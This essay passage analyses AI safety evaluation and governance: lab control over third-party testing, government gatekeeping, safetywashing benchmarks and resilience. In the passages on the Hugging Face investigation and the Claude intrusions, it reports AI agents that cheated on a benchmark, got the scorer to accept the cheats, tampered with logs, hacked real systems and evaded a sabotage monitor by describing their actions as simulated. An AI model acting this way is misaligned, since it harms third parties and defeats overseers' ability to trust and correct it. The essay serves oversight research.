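UK AISI published its own report on 4 August 2026. For Mythos 5.1, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report* earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied confidential information and let METR publish without their approval. The report still omitted some supporting context without marking each omission.

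The developer decides how to respond. On 23 October, eleven weeks after the institute's report, Anthropic published an analysis of the nine runs alongside an independent report on UK AISI's website. By then the institute had also stopped leaving internet access on by default.

Anthropic controlled only part of the UK AISI test. It supplied the model and decided what to do about the findings. The institute wrote the task, chose the conditions, ran the test and published the result. METR had less control over its evidence and its text than the institute did.

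### Questions that need a lab's permission

Voluntary access limits what an institute can ask, because different questions need different things.

| Question | What a tester needs | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Can an unreleased model plan a cyberattack? | The model with its safeguards off | The developer |
| Did training teach the model to cheat? | Records of its training and rewards | The developer |
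| Do users become dependent on a chatbot over a year? | Usage records, or a long study of volunteers | The developer, or anyone who can pay for the study |
| Does a hiring model treat applicants unfairly? | The model, and records of how employers use it | The developer and the employers |
| Can a chatbot change people's political views? | A public model and willing participants | Mostly the tester |

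An institute could ask a lab for training records, but the lab can refuse, and the institute will need its cooperation again for the next model. Officials therefore have a reason to prefer requests that the lab is likely to grant. There is no public evidence that an institute has dropped a question for this reason, though such a decision would leave few traces.

The focus on new models also limits what an institute can study. An institute with two weeks before a release will reasonably choose tests that produce results in that time, which rules out studies of emotional dependence.

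### What companies do with the findings

Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard looked for public evidence that outside evaluations change anything. Their paper, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Belfer Center published in November 2026, covers reports from March 2023 to August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations.

| Findings | Number |
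|---|---|
| All distinct findings, from 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may be a credible hazard under labs' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

No adequate response is on record for 86% of the significant findings (the last row), which leaves 25 that have one. To count as adequate, a response had to be a specific step, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly documented and attributed to the finding.

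Under this demanding definition, the study would record no response if a lab fixed a reported jailbreak the same afternoon but said nothing. OpenAI's fix after SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra came too late for the sample, and would in any case count only if OpenAI itself published the change and credited the finding. The 86% is therefore the share of findings with no public evidence of a response. The share that companies ignored is probably lower, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

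The sample also depends on the labs' definitions, because each of the 211 adverse findings had to involve a hazard that developers' own frameworks recognise. A finding that a chatbot isolates its users could easily be excluded. This restriction makes the result more awkward for the companies, since they left little evidence of acting even on dangers they had said they cared about. But the study can't show how they respond to other hazards.

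Governments did little better than companies, as Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, with binding action in only one case. They compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for access, response and follow-up. For example, a company might have 30 days to explain what it had done about a serious finding, and the evaluator could then test the model again.

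### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company invited outsiders to examine the incident, including Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three learned in a total of six days at OpenAI's premises.

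The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated computing environment, had used an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the agents took less than four hours to develop a way to cheat on every task in a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. They then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. A table of test scores would have revealed much less, and the investigators needed OpenAI's internal records to find this.

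However, OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 7 to 13 July. MIRI's review of reward hacking describes models exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems for more than two months before the attack, and most of that time falls outside the chosen week. OpenAI could also redact the report. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI's feedback also led to corrections and to changes in structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

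OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day the investigators released their 91-page report (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their remit, so METR did not verify OpenAI's account.

A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticized OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and wanted legislation to require it after serious incidents. That is a fair standard, but the board gets its powers from Congress. Without a similar law, OpenAI would probably have allowed no outside investigation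 if its terms had been refused.

The incident also exposes a gap in pre-deployment testing. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. A test just before release would have missed the prototype, however much access the tester had.

### Governments as gatekeepers

In September 2026, UK AISI lost early access to important American models, at least partly because of the White House. Anthropic made Mythos 5.1 available only to certain US organisations and did not give it to the institute. This was the first time the company had left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). METR, a Californian nonprofit, had tested the model.

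On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and gave another reason: "Because they're American companies". The labs had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the report.

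*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. UK AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for at least two weeks before those 17 days. The reversal let American labs share their models with the institute again, but it did not give the institute a right to them.

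Washington wanted to test first, but there is no sign that it objected to the questions UK AISI was asking. The order matters because a lab can delay a release to fix a problem much more easily than it can withdraw a product that millions of people are using. The September request fits a wider pattern. In July, Constantin (2026) had reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

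The White House has moved closer to CAISI, the US testing centre. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre's budget is small, which makes this a serious argument, and OpenAI itself has asked policymakers to give the centre more support.

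If the reports are right, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had a say in how America's testing centre operated while his office was deciding when Britain's could begin testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross to help manage the American centre about six months before October, according to a Reuters summary of reporting by The Information. Lutnick also invited Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. Cairncross's office later asked the labs to hold models back from the British.

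None of this proves that politicians changed a test result. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Until the centre publishes again, outsiders can't compare its findings from before and after the White House became more involved.

### Inspect and the persuasion experiments

Public bodies also shape testing through the tools they give away. Inspect, UK AISI's testing framework, divides a test into a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them, and a scorer. So an institute in another country can write 50 new hacking puzzles and reuse nearly everything else, which will also make its results easier to compare with Britain's.

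Inspect makes it easy to run tests made up of many separate tasks, often scored automatically. Such tests can also cover risks other than those the labs emphasise. UK AISI's experiment with career advice for teenagers would fit this format well, since a program can repeat the question and count the recommendations. Inspect is much less useful for studying harms that develop slowly, such as emotional dependence.

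Cavanaugh and Camilleri hope that Inspect will become the industry standard. That would lower costs for new testing firms and give UK AISI a continuing role in shaping the field. Labs and other testers would also start from one government institute's defaults when deciding many details of testing, such as what to record and how to mark an answer.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used human participants in its research on political persuasion, and it counts the resulting study among its featured work. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the institute and several universities describe three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants gave their opinion on a political issue, talked to a chatbot that argued for one side, and then gave their opinion again.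 The experiments used 19 models and 707 issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made.

Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more so. Tailoring the argument to the individual and the size of the model both mattered less than many people had feared. The most effective technique was to give many facts and pieces of evidence, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

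OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework eight months before the study appeared, so the institute was studying something that a leading lab no longer treated as a frontier risk. The institute could use models that were already available. The findings also call into question the usual focus on the largest new models, because someone could train a smaller public model to persuade. However, the experiments measured survey answers after a conversation that participants had agreed to have, and a voter at home might leave the chat almost immediately.

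## Did the labs' framings narrow or improve the field?

Critics of the frontier labs argue that the labs' framing of safety problems crowded out other problems, while defenders argue that it turned vague fears into tests that catch real faults. Both claims depend on a comparison with how the field would have developed if somebody else had written the early definitions. Both could be partly true, because a field can get much better at a few problems while neglecting others.

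### The case that the labs narrowed the field

The critics' argument has four premises:

1. The labs have outsized influence over safety research and policy.
2. Their interests favour problems that lie in the model and that a test can measure before release.
3. Public bodies took up those problems.
4. Other problems therefore got less attention than they would have had.

The labs clearly have influence. Their papers are widely cited, and ideas from a 2023 paper written largely by lab staff appear in British and European documents. It is harder to say whether this amounts to *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it regulates. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the companies, and resources concentrated in a few hands. AI meets all three. Policymakers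 who know they lack expertise also tend to consult experts, who often work for the companies.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for *information capture*, in which companies gain an advantage by giving regulators more technical material than anyone else can match. American agencies generally have to invite written comments on rules they propose. The researchers used language models to extract the evidence cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. If companies were capturing agencies this way, businesses should have supplied the most evidence. In comments of equal length, they supplied less, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

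This is evidence against one route to capture, but not against others. A company can shape a rule before an agency proposes it by supplying the terms in which officials think about the problem, and a study of comments won't detect that. Commenters who cite a lot of evidence also don't necessarily get their way. Tran and colleagues mention earlier research in which businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, and repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match an industry's wishes without the industry having captured anyone.

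Labs plausibly have a commercial interest in treating safety problems as faults in the model. A company can retrain a faulty model, publish a better score and keep selling it, but it may have to stop offering companionship to teenagers if the offer itself is the problem. However, a company that cared only about sales would want few tests that can delay a launch. A more innocent explanation is also possible, which is that engineers study what they know how to change.

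Public bodies adopted the labs' problems, most clearly in texts with legal force. The EU code's four compulsory risks and California's definition of catastrophic risk closely resemble a lab's framework. The evidence of adoption is weaker elsewhere, because NIST's profile omits loss of control from its twelve risks and UK AISI studies emotional dependence and political persuasion.

The claim that other problems lost attention is the hardest to establish, partly because a field's share of papers can fall even as its output grows. Suppose ethics researchers published 600 papers in 2020 and 1,000 in 2025, while safety researchers went from 50 to 1,200. Ethics would have fallen from 92% of the combined total to 45%, even though it published 400 more papers a year. Silva and Oduro found that safety papers overtook ethics papers, but that only compares the two fields, so it doesn't show that ethics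 lost attention.

One subject can displace another only if they compete for something scarce, such as a donor's money or a minister's time. Much of the philanthropic money in AI safety comes from people who worry about catastrophes. Without AI safety, they might have funded work on pandemics, but probably not audits of hiring software. The best evidence of a trade-off comes from inside the companies. In July 2023, *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson) pointed out that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. Managers may well have funded the safety work by cutting those teams. But technology companies were laying off staff of all kinds at the time, so the cuts might have happened anyway.

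### Lawsuits over chatbots and children

Harm to children from chatbots is probably the best test of the claim of neglect. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, along with its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son in Florida had died by suicide after months of conversations with the company's chatbots. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over the conversations he had with ChatGPT before he also died by suicide.

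Both families blamed the product's design, alleging that the companies had built chatbots that seemed human and encouraged emotional dependence, and had failed to protect or warn young users. Their lawyers could make this case under the law on negligence and defective products, without the labs' vocabulary. The judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead in May 2025, but Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) traces such harms to the earlier decision to make AI systems conversational at all, and calls for a stronger focus on systems that aren't.

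In November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility, telling the court that the boy had misused ChatGPT and citing its terms of use, which forbid users to bypass its safety measures. This argument is close to the jailbreak framing, which treats anyone who gets around a refusal as an attacker. That framing makes sense for a man who wants a weapon, but it fits badly when the user is a 16-year-old in distress who is also the person harmed.

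The labs' usual tests of safeguards, which score single replies, also missed part of the problem. When the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. The labs could have caught this with their own methods, without a year-long study of users. A program could play a distressed teenager in 500 long conversations over a weekend, and a clinician could check whether the replies got worse after the hundredth message.

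The labs' definitions can explain little about the death of the boy in Florida, because he died in February 2024, when Britain's institute was three months old. Even a very broad agenda would hardly have produced results by then. It is more plausible that a different agenda would have helped the boy in California, who died 14 months later.

Governments also might not have acted sooner without the labs' influence. Social media is a rough comparison, because it raised similar worries about children and no AI lab defined its risks. Facebook opened to the general public from the age of 13 in 2006, and dozens of American states sued its parent company over harm to children in 2023, 17 years later. California passed its law on companion chatbots less than three years after ChatGPT's release. The comparison is imperfect because legislators had learned from social media, but it's hard to reconcile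 with the idea that talk of bioweapons kept legislators from addressing harm to children.

The labs did give some attention to chatbots' psychological effects on users. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 adults, in which people who used ChatGPT more each day tended to report more loneliness and dependence. But no lab had set a threshold based on such a finding.

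### Two other possible causes

Some of what critics blame on the labs may have started elsewhere. Kroll and colleagues quote Ahmed's study, which concluded that the existential-risk community "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions". If so, the labs took on a narrow agenda by hiring from that community. Governments also had their own security priorities.

One way to compare these explanations is to ask which problems each would have put on the official lists. The table gives rough judgements.

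| Problem | Usual in labs' frameworks | Priority of the existential-risk community | Older concern of police or security ministries | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Put them on nearly every list |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | No | Included it in the EU code and California's SB 53 |
| AI-made sexual images of children | No | No | Yes | Set up a British team and an EU ban |
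| Discrimination | No | No | No | Mostly made it optional or dropped it |
| Emotional dependence | No | No | No | Left it mainly to separate laws on chatbots |

Security priorities are enough to explain the focus on weapons and images of children. They don't explain the focus on loss of control, which must have come from the labs, the community or both. The table can't show which, because the entries for the labs and the community match in every row.

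The labs and the existential-risk community do disagree about whether to keep building more powerful models. Better tests wouldn't satisfy Yudkowsky, who expects any superintelligence built with current methods to cause extinction. The labs want to build such systems and test them as they go. Governments have mostly chosen testing and thresholds, which is how the labs propose to address the community's fear. They may have done so for economic reasons, but the community's influence can't fully explain their choice on this question.

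### Research, policy and the concept

How much narrowing there was depends on whether the claim is about research, policy or the meaning of "safety".

The evidence that the labs narrowed the field is weakest for research. University researchers kept publishing on bias while the companies published little on it, and the gap on high-risk uses is small, at 4% of companies' papers against 6% of universities'. There is little sign that academics moved away from problems outside the labs' focus, as we would expect if the labs had drawn everyone towards their own.

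There is good evidence that policy narrowed in the duties that apply specifically to frontier developers. The EU code, for example, leaves discrimination to each company's judgement. Other laws cover some of the omitted harms, so governments as a whole paid attention to more than their frontier rules cover. The gap is largest for discrimination, because the EU also postponed the duties meant to address it. Elected politicians made many of these decisions for their own reasons, so the labs' share of the blame is hard to estimate.

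The concept of safety seems to have narrowed most. Wang points out that the White House's 2022 blueprint, which treated discrimination as a safety matter, drew on conventional safety science. The blueprint also covered limits on the use of data. Within two years, governments had opened several "AI safety institutes" whose main work was testing the most capable models. By 2025, Harding and Kirk-Giannini had to argue for the kind of broad concept of safety that the blueprint had used without argument. A change in a word's meaning does harm mainly when it affects how money and duties are assigned, as it did when British officials could describe bias as a matter for some other part of government.

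### The case that the labs improved the field

Defenders can use the same structure to argue that the labs made vague worries testable, that the tests found real faults, that the problems the labs had predicted then occurred, and that no other group could have done all this so soon.

The labs helped make safety worries testable. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and DeepMind's simulated worlds gave researchers something to build and measure. Academics worked out the mathematics of reward hacking, and researchers mostly outside the frontier labs automated the search for jailbreaks.

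Tests have found many real faults too. By late 2025, UK AISI had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested, and OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio found that an early variant would help people evade screening. The evidence in the research papers is less secure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* includes a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited a replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. One person coded the sample, and with only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations properly, which is a better rate than in many fields.

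The evidence that the predicted problems occurred became much stronger in the summer of 2026.

### The Claude intrusions

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It found another in August and published an assessment of all four in September. In each case, an outside testing company had set a capture-the-flag exercise, like the one UK AISI used. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic had switched off the usual hacking safeguards, as is normal for such tests.

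In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from, and 15 systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation.

In July, Anthropic largely accepted that explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew this judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own account. Its researchers had rerun the model from various points in the record after editing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

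The labs had anticipated some of this in their own vocabulary. Anthropic traces the incidents to *recklessness* and to *biased reasoning*, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It had described milder cases of both in earlier system cards. For example, Claude Fable 5 had rationalised fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical.

The concept of reward hacking also helped, because researchers could test it experimentally. They built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face and ran it on eight production models, none of which attacked. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that they had deliberately trained to exploit its rewards attacked in 38% of runs. This is good evidence that habits learned from faulty rewards can lead to much more serious behavior, but it doesn't establish that reward hacking caused the real intrusions.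 Anthropic suspects that reward hacking explains most of the difference between its models in a related test, but has not confirmed a root cause. The milder forms of biased reasoning didn't become more common as training went on.

The vocabulary also missed a good deal:

- Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Its testing before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.
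- Before the incidents, it had not been tracking biased reasoning closely.
- A monitor built to catch sabotage would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning described them as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the rate rose to about 50%.

One important cause was a human decision about which of two versions of Mythos 5 to release. Anthropic had trained one version with exercises in which a task was impossible and the model earned its reward by accepting this. Staff found the version without those exercises much more usable. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls this a mistake. A system-safety engineer would recognise the situation, in which a product team accepted a small and uncertain loss of safety in exchange for an improvement customers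 would notice.

McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, draws a different lesson from the July report. He sees failures of containment, to which decades-old principles of computer security still apply. He is right that nobody outside would have been harmed if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But containment doesn't change how the model behaves. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. In all of those harmful runs, the model had written that some part of the situation was fake. This time it was correct, so the figures may overstate how harmfully it would behave in the real world.

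Only Anthropic could have done the assessment, which involved searching 481 million of its own records and comparing two unreleased versions of its model. That advantage comes from owning the model, however, and an investigator with legal powers could use the same records. METR has since agreed to investigate the incidents with wide access to records and staff. Research like this needed the labs' cooperation, but that doesn't show it needed their definitions of safety problems.

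### Lazar and Nelson's objection

Better tests don't settle who should decide what to test, which is the main point of an article in *Science* by Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The article appeared four months before the first summit, when Britain had just put £100 million into the task force that became UK AISI. As governments were setting their research priorities, Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate. They wanted a *sociotechnical* approach, which treats harm as a product of people, institutions and technology together.

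The Claude intrusions support them to some extent, because an account limited to the model would leave out the contractor's misconfiguration and the preference for a more usable product.

Defenders of the labs' framings can reply that a sociotechnical approach is easier to endorse than to carry out. An official with two weeks to test a new model needs specific methods, and the labs had some to offer. But they had these partly because they had the money and access to develop them. If Britain had spent a third of its £100 million on studying how people used chatbots, it might have had sociotechnical methods as well by 2025.

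Some safety researchers have also accepted much of the criticism. Victoria Krakovna, who led DeepMind's article on specification gaming, and Kirk-Giannini, who argued for the broad definition of safety, later co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* with Curtis, Iyer and others. The two camps are therefore less separate than the dispute suggests. But job applicants and parents still have little say in the agenda if the same researchers only add a topic to their list.

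### Benchmarks that mostly track capability

Another objection is that some of the labs' apparent progress on safety is just progress in capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on 26 chatbots in *Safetywashing*. They statistically combined each model's results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on benchmarks meant to measure safety.

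Their measure, Spearman's correlation, compares rankings. If *n* models have no tied ranks and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

If five models rank the same on capability and safety except that the top two swap places, the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. A high correlation means that a company could raise its safety score just by training a more capable model, while a negative one means that more capable models tend to score lower on safety.

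| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervision of models on long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
| HarmBench, human-written attacks | Resistance to jailbreaks | −31.4% |
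| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues call it *safetywashing* when a company presents such scores as progress on safety. For example, they found that Google DeepMind had reported one part of a bias test as a safety measure, although scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

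The results are more favorable to two of the labs' main framings, jailbreaks and weapons knowledge. Scores on these tests don't improve automatically as models get more capable, so a better score probably means that somebody did safety work. The same is true of several bias benchmarks, which suggests that the labs neglected a subject that was no harder to measure separately from capability. Scores on tests of "alignment" in the sense of pleasing users do rise with capability, which matters because training on human feedback was the largest category in the labs' safety research.

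The study covered 26 models, so a correlation smaller than about 39% in either direction could easily arise by chance, and the exact figures for bias and jailbreaks mean little. A property can correlate highly with capability and still matter, since users are better off if more capable models really do give fewer false answers. Ren and colleagues argue that in such cases researchers should work on problems that greater capability won't solve. The study tested chatbots from early 2024, and the result for sycophancy in particular may have changed since.

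Some people who worry mainly about extinction also complain that donors fund work on current chatbots, such as looking for jailbreaks or monitoring outputs, in the belief that it reduces existential risk, when any company with a product to sell would need to do that work anyway. If a foundation pays for $2 million of filter testing that a company would otherwise have funded, the same tests get done and the company can spend the $2 million on building a more capable model. Ren and colleagues say researchers may be tempted to present ordinary work as safety research to appeal to funders.

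This objection is serious for grants that fund work companies would buy themselves, but much weaker for independent testing, because a company has little reason to pay an outsider to publish bad news about its product. The intrusions also make it harder to separate product safety from existential risk. Anthropic's exercises in accepting that a task is impossible are ordinary product training, and they reduced the behaviour that people who fear a loss of control worry about most.

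### Societal resilience

Most of the disputes so far concern which harms to test for, but Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, focus more on the remedy. The three, who founded the research organisation STABL in November 2026, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by how fast people and organisations can change. They favour many defences against AI's risks, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience "the most neglected component today".

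*Resilience* is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor and Narayanan give examples in an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. If a model can help someone design a pathogen, a lab might train it to refuse, and a government might delay its release. A resilient society would also screen orders for synthetic DNA and keep track of dangerous materials. These measures work whether the buyer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook. To guard against cyberattacks, governments could pay for security testing at hospitals and schools. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions on models help for a few months at most, because models that anyone can download soon catch up.

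On this view, the labs' framing narrowed the range of remedies considered more than the range of harms. Biological weapons and cyberattacks remain top concerns, but most of the work of preventing them would happen outside the model. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that governments neglect resilience less because of the labs than because it requires many agencies and legislators to cooperate, which the American government does badly. Restricting a few AI companies is easier to justify and needs only the president's administration to act.

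People who expect faster progress find this unconvincing. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will be so capable that arguments about practical bottlenecks will no longer matter. If that is right, DNA screening and better-defended hospitals won't help for long. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously and plan to measure progress towards it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. Evidence can therefore settle part of the disagreement, though perhaps not in time to be useful.

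The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large share of OpenAI, also supports the idea. Its *Resilience in the age of AI* calls for a "resilience ecosystem" and compares AI to electricity, which became safe through many layers of protection. It mentions harm to young people as well as biological risks. Resilience appeals to any AI company because it doesn't restrict what the company can sell. Anyone who distrusts the labs' preference for testing because it suits their interests should be at least as wary of this proposal. Training school counsellors to notice when a pupil depends on a chatbot is useful, but the pupil still goes home to the same chatbot, which the families who sued wanted the companies to change.
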